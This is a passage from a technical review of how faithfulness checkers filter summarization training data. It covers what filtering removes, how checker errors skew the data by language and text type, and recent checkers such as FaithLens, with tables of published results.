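Narayan and colleagues then deleted the unsupported entries from the model's list before it wrote the summary, which left plain "Leahy". With both filtering and deletion, people's ratings on the harder articles rose to 3.85 for faithfulness and 3.46 for overall quality, the highest of any system tested. Specificity, which measures agreement with the references on names, dates and numbers, fell to 31.2, the lowest of any system.

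### Important facts from the source

The FROST experiment has no control model trained on a random subset of the data, so it can't show how much of the small ROUGE loss comes from training on less data. Guo and colleagues trained one. They also calculated ROUGE-2 only on test articles that pass their filter, so adding unsupported details does little to raise a model's score.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random subset | Filtered |
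|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 21.78 | 20.27 | 21.50 |
| XL-Sum (English) | 20.99 | 19.63 | 20.78 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 23.77 | 22.80 | 23.67 |

Removing more than 40% of the pairs at random lowered scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points, while removing the same number with the filter lowered them by 0.1 to 0.3. Choosing which pairs to keep therefore offset most of the loss from having fewer. Some of this advantage may be stylistic, since the filtered training references probably resemble the filtered test references. Nan and colleagues, who also tested on filtered articles, found similarly small losses in entity recall.

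BLANC, the fill-in-the-blanks test, doesn't use the reference summary. Filtering raised BLANC scores slightly on XSum and XL-Sum but lowered them on CNN/DailyMail from 0.1593 to 0.1556, a drop about two thirds as large as the one from removing examples at random. Filtering apparently does make models leave out some information when the dataset has few unsupported references to remove. On XL-Sum, stricter filters raised BLANC and lowered ROUGE-2, so Guo and colleagues chose a threshold that compromised between the two.

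Filtering for faithfulness cannot correct omissions in the references, because a reference that leaves out important facts can easily pass a checker. A model trained on the filtered data may then leave out important facts too. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) describes references that report an event without saying who took part. It also gives an example in which a fine-tuned BART model summarised only the first of four news events in an article, while GPT-4 covered all four at a similar length.

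### True details that the source omits

Background details can be useful even when the source doesn't contain them. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) found such details in 20 of 50 reference summaries of charts and noted that they made the summaries more interesting, though readers couldn't verify them from the chart. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) argues that models should sometimes add them. For example, where an article mentions only "Mr Juncker", BART identifies him as Jean-Claude Juncker, the European Commission president. Both additions are true and help readers who don't know the name.

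Five people checked 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of XSum articles. If the source didn't support an entity, they looked it up online, and they counted it as false if they found nothing either way. They judged 67.7% of the entities supported, 15.5% unsupported but true, and 14.8% unsupported and false. The other 1.9% misused information from the source. So about half of the entities BART added from outside the source were true.

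Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of such additions were wrong. However, they studied older models, and their annotators marked stretches of text, which could include an entire summary if it missed the point of the article. Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately, so a correct name counted as true even in a bad summary.

They then built a detector to separate true additions from false ones. It blanks out an entity e in the summary and uses language models to estimate two probabilities:

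prior = p(e | rest of the summary)

posterior = p(e | rest of the summary, source)

An article about Juncker's proposals should make "Jean-Claude" likely even if it never gives his first name, but no article should make an invented name much more likely. The average posterior probability, which takes the article into account, was 0.76 for supported entities, 0.60 for unsupported but true ones and 0.13 for unsupported and false ones. The detector compares each new entity with labelled ones by its prior and posterior probabilities and whether it appears in the source, then assigns the most common label among the 20 nearest.

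The classifier distinguished true entities from false ones with 91% accuracy, compared with 81% for a rule that treats every entity missing from the source as false. It was less reliable at picking out useful background, since only 61% of the entities it labelled unsupported but true belonged in that category. It also recognised only 56% of the entities that were unsupported and false.

Cao and colleagues used the detector to study the effect of noisy training data. They divided XSum into about 50,000 clean pairs, in which every entity in the reference occurs in the source, and about 150,000 potentially noisy ones. They trained BART on 50,000 clean pairs, on 50,000 noisy pairs and on mixtures such as 25,000 of each, then tested every model on the full test set. As the share of noisy pairs rose, ROUGE-1 rose and the share of entities that the detector classed as true fell. PEGASUS showed the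 same trend. When trained only on clean pairs, BART had a ROUGE-1 of 40.6 and PEGASUS had 45.0. The detector classed 91.8% of BART's entities and 84.8% of PEGASUS's as true.

Because the number of pairs stayed the same, a smaller training set can't explain the clean models' lower ROUGE. Much of the drop probably comes from adding fewer details that aren't in the source. The BART model trained on 50,000 noisy pairs produced 7,358 entities that were missing from the source but that the detector classed as true, and 50.5% of them also appeared in the reference, or about one for every three test articles. If each matching entity contributes one or two words to a 21-word reference, together they add roughly 1.5 to 3 points of ROUGE-1 that a model using only the source would be unlikely to get.

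The matches with the references are evidence that noisy pairs teach a model some accurate background knowledge, which filtering would remove. Much of that knowledge seems to come from XSum itself. For the true additions in which a model trained on XSum had much higher confidence than one trained on CNN/DailyMail, the entity appeared an average of 2.19 times in the ten most similar XSum training examples, compared with 0.77 times in the ten most similar CNN/DailyMail examples.

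But the same pairs also teach the model to add a detail when it doesn't know the right one. A reader who sees "Liam Leahy on a two-year deal" can't tell which half is wrong. If the additions are right only about half the time, losing the right ones along with the wrong ones seems reasonable where readers rely on the summary instead of the article.

Penalizing false entities, rather than filtering out references, may preserve more of the entities that are unsupported but true. Cao and colleagues trained BART on all the references with a penalty for entities that the detector classed as false. The share of entities classed as true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, while ROUGE-1 fell only from 45.1 to 44.6. The share classed as unsupported but true also rose, from 21.4% to 24.0%. The gains in both shares may be overstated, because the same detector was used to set the penalties and to measure the results.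 However, DAE, which was not used in training, also accepted more of the summaries (37.3%, up from 34.6%).

Another way to keep the background is to give the model a source for it. *MiRANews* (Xu, Dušek and colleagues, 2021) paired news articles with other reports of the same event. About 28% of the facts in the reference summaries matched one of the other reports more closely than the article. Models that also received these reports produced 55% fewer hallucinations than models that received only the article. With such extra sources, a filter might not need to discard an article and its summary.

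### Which pairs disappear from training

Nobody seems to have published an audit of the topics or types of article that faithfulness filters remove, but a few papers report text lengths and entity counts before and after filtering. The figures below come from Xiao and Carenini, whose filter removes any pair with an unmatched entity in the reference.

| Dataset | Pairs kept | Words in source | Words in reference | Entities in reference |
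|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 37% | 691 → 672 | 52 → 47 | 5.9 → 4.4 |
| XSum | 21% | 374 → 483 | 21 → 21 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| PubMed (biomedical papers) | 27% | 3,049 → 3,165 | 202 → 179 | 6.4 → 3.4 |
| Scientific preprints | 33% | 6,033 → 6,479 | 272 → 164 | 6.0 → 2.3 |

The filter tends to remove references with many entities because every entity has to match the source for the reference to pass. In XSum, about 40% of the entities in the references match. If the matches were independent, a reference with one entity would pass 40% of the time and a reference with three would pass 6% of the time. A longer article is more likely to mention a given entity, which may be why the XSum articles that remain after filtering are 29% longer than average.

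A model trained on the filtered preprints would probably write much shorter abstracts with fewer names, even if the longer ones were mostly sound. In news, filtering may do more harm to match reports and stories about appointments, which depend on names, than to features, but nobody seems to have checked.

Other filters change the data differently. When Guo and colleagues filtered with three combined checkers, the average article got shorter but the average reference did not. References stayed the same length on XSum and XL-Sum and grew from 54 to 56 words on CNN/DailyMail. The paper's figures imply that the discarded XSum articles averaged about 465 words and the remaining ones 405. The relative gap was similar on the other two datasets.

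In the hospital data of *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, filtering raised the average number of entities per reference from 50 to 55. The filter allowed up to 10% unsupported entities, so a long reference could stay in the data with one unmatched drug name. It probably kept a larger share of references for patients with more documentation, because well-supported references tended to come with more notes and more types of note. A model trained on the filtered data would have fewer sparse records to learn from.

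Some of the discarded pairs are not worth keeping. Tejaswin and colleagues found that almost 14% of their Gigaword sample had incomplete or irrelevant references, including a rugby report with the headline "London testing, please ignore". But another headline, about the United States taking credit for a ceasefire, ends with the reporter's name, and a strict name filter would reject this otherwise useful example only because of that name.

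Filtering can also change the balance between languages. Aharoni and colleagues found that in 42 of 45 languages, fewer than half of the XL-Sum pairs passed their entailment filter. The exceptions were English, Japanese and Nepali, so together they make up a larger share of the filtered data than of the original.

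## How the checker's own errors shape the filtered data

When a checker passes an unsupported reference, the reference stays in the training data and the network continues to learn from it to produce unsupported statements. The checker can also reject sound pairs. These false rejections do the most harm when they affect one kind of pair more than another, because the filtered data then differ from the original in unintended ways.

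### Unsupported pairs that pass

The entailment model that Roit and colleagues used as a filter passed 60% of the XSum training pairs. They also had three people judge whether each of 100 test-set references was fully supported by its article, and only 23.6% of the judgements were "yes".

Suppose the training references resemble the test references. Then about 2,360 of every 10,000 training pairs are supported, and the filter keeps 6,000. Even if it keeps every supported pair, the other 3,640 pairs, or 61% of the filtered data, are unsupported.

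The true number is higher if the checker also rejects some supported pairs. Let h be the share of supported pairs, a the share of those that pass, and b the share of unsupported pairs that pass. The pass rate is then

p = h·a + (1 − h)·b

If 23.6% of the pairs are supported and the checker keeps 60% of all pairs, it passes 48% of the unsupported pairs if it passes every supported one, and 54% if it passes 80% of the supported ones. Filtering therefore raises the supported share of the training data from 24% to at most 39%, which may be one reason human judges noticed so little difference in the filtered model's summaries.

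These figures depend on how strict the raters are. Roit and colleagues told their raters to answer "no" for any slight deviation. Tejaswin and colleagues found that 45% of XSum references were supported, and at that rate the minimum number of unsupported pairs falls from 3,640 to 1,500.

The checker also accepts more generated summaries than the raters do. Across four of Roit and colleagues' models, it accepted between 64% and 95% of the summaries, while the raters approved between 27% and 57%, with a gap of 37 to 44 points for each model. A higher threshold would narrow the gap but also reject more sound pairs. Aharoni and colleagues report a score of 77.9 for what appears to be the same checker on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues annotated, which means that it scores a randomly drawn supported summary higher than a randomly drawn unsupported one about 78% of the time.

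The same arithmetic gives the smallest possible share of unsupported pairs in the data that other XSum filters keep. The last two columns show this minimum under the stricter and the more lenient human estimate.

| Filter | Pairs kept | Minimum unsupported, if 23.6% of references are supported | Minimum unsupported, if 45% are supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nan and colleagues (names) | 66% | 64% | 32% |
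| Roit and colleagues (entailment) | 60% | 61% | 25% |
| Guo and colleagues (three checkers) | 58% | 59% | 22% |
| Narayan and colleagues (names, dates, numbers) | 31% | 23% | 0% |
| Xiao and Carenini (entities) | 21% | 0% | 0% |

A zero means only that all the remaining pairs could be supported, not that they are.

### Supported pairs that fail

Pass rates can also reveal false rejections. Guo and colleagues use three checkers and discard a fixed quarter of the pairs under each, whatever the dataset. Their pass rate therefore depends on how much the three discarded sets overlap and hardly at all on how many references are sound. The table compares this pass rate with the judgements of Hasan and colleagues, who assessed all three datasets in the same way.

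| Dataset | References supported (human judges) | Pairs kept by the filter | Minimum error, as a share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 28.3% | 58.0% | 29.7% wrongly kept |
| XL-Sum (English) | 62.6% | 52.6% | 10.0% wrongly rejected |
| CNN/DailyMail | 75.4% | 53.5% | 21.9% wrongly rejected |

A fixed quota removes too little from a noisy dataset and too much from a clean one. The filter kept more of XSum than of the other two datasets, although XSum has by far the worst references. On CNN/DailyMail, it discarded at least 63,000 sound pairs, if the judges' sample is representative.

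If a checker rejected supported pairs at random, the main harm would be a smaller training set. But suppose it rejects paraphrases more often than near-copies. Of 3,000 supported pairs, half have references that nearly copy the source and half have references that paraphrase it. If the checker passes 95% of the near-copies and 65% of the paraphrases, the share of paraphrases falls from 50% to about 41%.

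| Supported pairs | Before filtering | Pass | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies | 1,500 | 1,425 | 75 |
| Paraphrases | 1,500 | 975 | 525 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,400 | 600 |

Filtering reduces paraphrases from 50% of the supported pairs to about 41%, because the checker wrongly rejects them more often than it rejects the other supported pairs. Paraphrases make up seven-eighths of the wrongly rejected pairs. A checker that passed 80% of both kinds would also lose 600 supported pairs, but paraphrases would still make up 50% of those that remained.

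Checker scores tend to rise with the amount of copying, so there is good reason to expect some difference. Durmus and colleagues, who call copying a spurious cue, found the same tendency in chatbot replies. Scores from an entailment-based checker correlated at 0.37 with human judgements of whether a reply followed from the evidence, and at 0.51 with density, a measure of copying.

The checker trained to rely less on this cue has a second component that tries to predict density from the checker's internal representation of the summary. Training reverses the learning signal from this component, so the representation becomes less useful for predicting density. The correlation between the checker's scores and density was 0.28, less than half of FactCC's. Among faithful systems that don't copy heavily, the same network ranked 59% of pairs correctly with the extra component and 28% without it,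 so the improvement came from suppressing the cue rather than from a better network.

Neither this evidence nor the filtering experiments give the pass rates for supported paraphrases and supported near-copies. Roit and colleagues' filtered model copied barely more than the unfiltered one, which suggests the difference between the two rates was small for their checker on XSum. The difference could be larger on Gigaword, where the references vary more in how much they copy.

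### Languages

Aharoni and colleagues applied the same checker and threshold to all 45 languages, but the pass rate varied widely and was highest for Japanese. If differences in the references caused this variation, human raters should find the Japanese references unusually well supported. The table compares the checker's judgments with the raters' judgments, both on the references and on summaries by the model trained on every pair.

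| Language | References: checker | References: raters | Model's summaries: checker | Model's summaries: raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 69% | 7% | 77% | 11% |
| English | 60% | 30% | 68% | 38% |
| Indonesian | 52% | 14% | 68% | 38% |
| Bengali | 49% | 61% | 71% | 79% |
| Turkish | 44% | 47% | 62% | 52% |
| Gujarati | 30% | 45% | 63% | 48% |
| Marathi | 29% | 52% | 62% | 61% |

The raters found the Japanese references the worst of these seven and the Marathi ones among the best, which is almost the reverse of the checker's order. Across 28 of the languages, the correlation between the pass rate and the raters' approval is −0.36, or −0.19 without Japanese. Pass rates are evidently a poor guide to which languages have the cleanest references.

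That doesn't prove the checker wrong about Japanese. Different people rated each language, and the Japanese raters accepted no more than 19% of the summaries from any model. They may have been stricter, even though all raters had to pass a screening test.

Comparing references with generated summaries in the same language largely removes this problem, because the same group rated both. In Marathi, the checker approves 62% of the model's summaries and the raters approve 61%. For the references, the checker's approval rate is 33 points lower and the raters' is 9 points lower. In Gujarati, the drops are 33 and 3 points, and in English both are 8 points. The checker thus seems much stricter than people on references written by Marathi and Gujarati journalists, perhaps because these reword the article more than a model does.

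By the raters' standard, the filter wrongly rejected at least 23% of the Marathi pairs, or about 2,500 of 10,903. This estimate is rough because it applies ratings of 100 test references to the training set.

A shortage of training examples in some languages explains little of the difference in pass rates between languages. The checker learned from entailment examples in 15 languages, which include 13 of the 45 in XL-Sum. The average pass rate was 44% in those 13 and 40% in the others, and the language with the highest rate, Japanese, was not among the 13. The checker's accuracy on short entailment examples ranged from 86% in Urdu to 94% in English, but judging these is much easier than judging whether a news article supports a summary.

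Smaller checkers can fail much more severely. Qiu and colleagues tested several in six languages on the translated XSum pairs used to build mFACT. Pairs were labelled faithful if the four English checkers scored them highest. A multilingual BERT model trained on ordinary entailment examples accepted only 8.4% of these faithful pairs. The same type of model accepted 28.3% when trained on the untranslated English pairs and 95.1% when trained on translated pairs.

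But the 95.1% measures agreement with the four English checkers rather than with human judgments. When human judges compared summaries in the six languages, their preferences had a correlation of 0.45 with scores from the model trained on translated pairs and 0.22 with scores from the ordinary entailment model.

The entailment model was still useful for weighting the training loss. Qiu and colleagues trained summarisers in the six languages, tested them in English and scored the results with DAE. Weighting by the entailment model raised the average score from 80.1 to 84.9, nearly as much as weighting by the model trained on translated pairs (85.3). A pair filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded almost all the faithful pairs, but weighting depends on relative scores, so it can work even when every score is too low. The threshold may therefore cause part of the problem with other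 languages, and a developer could set it separately for each language using a small set of human judgements.

Aharoni and colleagues also used most of their human ratings to train a checker that predicts whether people would find a summary fully supported. On held-out ratings, its predictions correlated at 0.57 with the raters' answers, compared with 0.36 for the entailment model they had used as the filter. They suggest using such models to inspect datasets, but did not repeat the filtering with one.

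### Types of text and types of error

A checker that works on one English dataset may fail on another. Goyal and Durrett tested this using balanced accuracy, which averages a checker's accuracy on supported summaries with its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores 50%. They trained some checkers on reference summaries that a program had altered, for example by swapping names or numbers, and others on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the errors.

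| Checker's training examples | Tested on CNN/DailyMail | Tested on XSum |
|---|---|---|
| References altered by a program | 76.7% | 51.2% |
| XSum summaries marked by people | 55.9% | 78.7% |

The 55.9% is for the best of the three designs tested, and the other figures are for DAE. Each kind of training works on one dataset but does little better than guessing on the other. The checkers trained on altered references scored over 90% on new examples altered in the same way, so a high score on artificial errors is weak evidence that a checker can detect real ones.

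XSum and CNN/DailyMail lead models to make different mistakes. In 100 summaries by a BART model trained on XSum, 60% of the errors were additions that weren't in the article. In a set of CNN/DailyMail summaries by ten models, only 14% contained errors, and most of the errors came from shortening or merging sentences. One summary said two Delaware boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The details all appear in the source, but the model combined them incorrectly.

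Guo and colleagues got more encouraging results when they validated DAE. On the FRANK collection of annotated summaries, its scores correlated better with human judgements on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. One possible reason their results differ from Goyal and Durrett's is that they averaged DAE's scores over all the grammatical links in a summary, whereas Goyal and Durrett failed a summary if a single link seemed unsupported. As with languages, a checker's ranking may carry over to a new kind of text better than its yes-or-no verdicts.

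Some errors are hard to detect in any dataset. All three of Guo and colleagues' checkers did worst on discourse errors, in which a summary gets the relation between two statements wrong, such as their order in time or which caused the other. Nan and colleagues' name filter ignores dates and numbers, so a reference summary with an invented death toll can pass.

Filtering changes the mix of errors as well as their number when the checker catches some kinds more often than others. Suppose that 80 of 100 unsupported references add a detail and 20 connect two facts wrongly, and that the checker catches 70% of the first kind and 20% of the second. Of the unsupported references that remain, 24 add a detail and 16 connect facts wrongly, so the share of errors that are wrong connections rises from 20% to 40%.

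This probably matters little for references written by journalists, since few of those references misuse information from the source. It matters more for model-written references, because misused information accounted for the other 40% of the BART model's errors. Someone who replaces journalists' references with generated ones therefore needs a checker that is good at detecting misused information.

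### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

Checkers have improved a good deal since most of the filtering experiments. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give both a verdict and an explanation. They started with labelled public examples and had a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, write an explanation for each. They then discarded an example if the larger model's verdict contradicted the label, if the explanation did not make the right label more probable, or if the example did not help with a varied set of other examples. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts and explanations that led an untrained Llama model to the right answer.

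The scores below are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the two verdicts and averages the two results. The maximum score is 100.

| Checker | Average of 12 tasks | CNN/DailyMail summaries | XSum summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 84.4 | 86.8 | 76.8 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 62.3 | 74.9 |
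| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | 68.0 |

XSum is still difficult. GPT-5.2 scored 13 points below its average on it, and the best XSum score in the comparison was 81.5, from OpenAI's o3-mini.

Suppose a checker correctly classifies 80% of supported pairs and 80% of unsupported ones. In a dataset like XSum, with 2,500 supported pairs in 10,000, it would keep 2,000 of them along with 1,500 unsupported pairs, so 57% of the filtered data would be supported. In a dataset like CNN/DailyMail, with 8,000 supported pairs in 10,000, it would keep 6,400 of them along with 400 unsupported pairs. The filtered data would then be 94% supported, but half of the 3,200 rejected pairs would have been supported too. Equally accurate filters can therefore have very different effects depending on how much of the original data is unsupported.

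Some of the checkers' measured errors may be errors in the benchmarks. Si and colleagues used cleaned versions of their two test collections because earlier work had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and 6.6% mislabelled. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) uses GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as checkers and has people adjudicate. Each model explains its verdict and quotes the shortest passage it considers unsupported, so reviewers have a specific claim to confirm or reject. The quoted passage could also be deleted or masked while keeping the rest of the pair, though each model reports only the first error it finds.

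Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to checking training data. Si and colleagues report that checking 1,200 examples costs $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. At those rates, checking all 204,045 XSum training pairs would cost about $17 with FaithLens or $2,600 with GPT-5.2.

However, Si and colleagues tested FaithLens only as a detector, and did not train a summariser on pairs it had selected. Two of the checkers in the table have been used as filters, AlignScore by Paraskevopoulou and colleagues and GPT-4o by Huang and colleagues, and they have the two lowest averages. AlignScore's very low score on CNN/DailyMail may overstate its weakness as a filter, since Paraskevopoulou and colleagues selected the highest-ranked pairs and needed no fixed threshold. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts directly to choose which summaries to keep, and GPT-4o scored only 62.3 on CNN/DailyMail,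 one of their three datasets.
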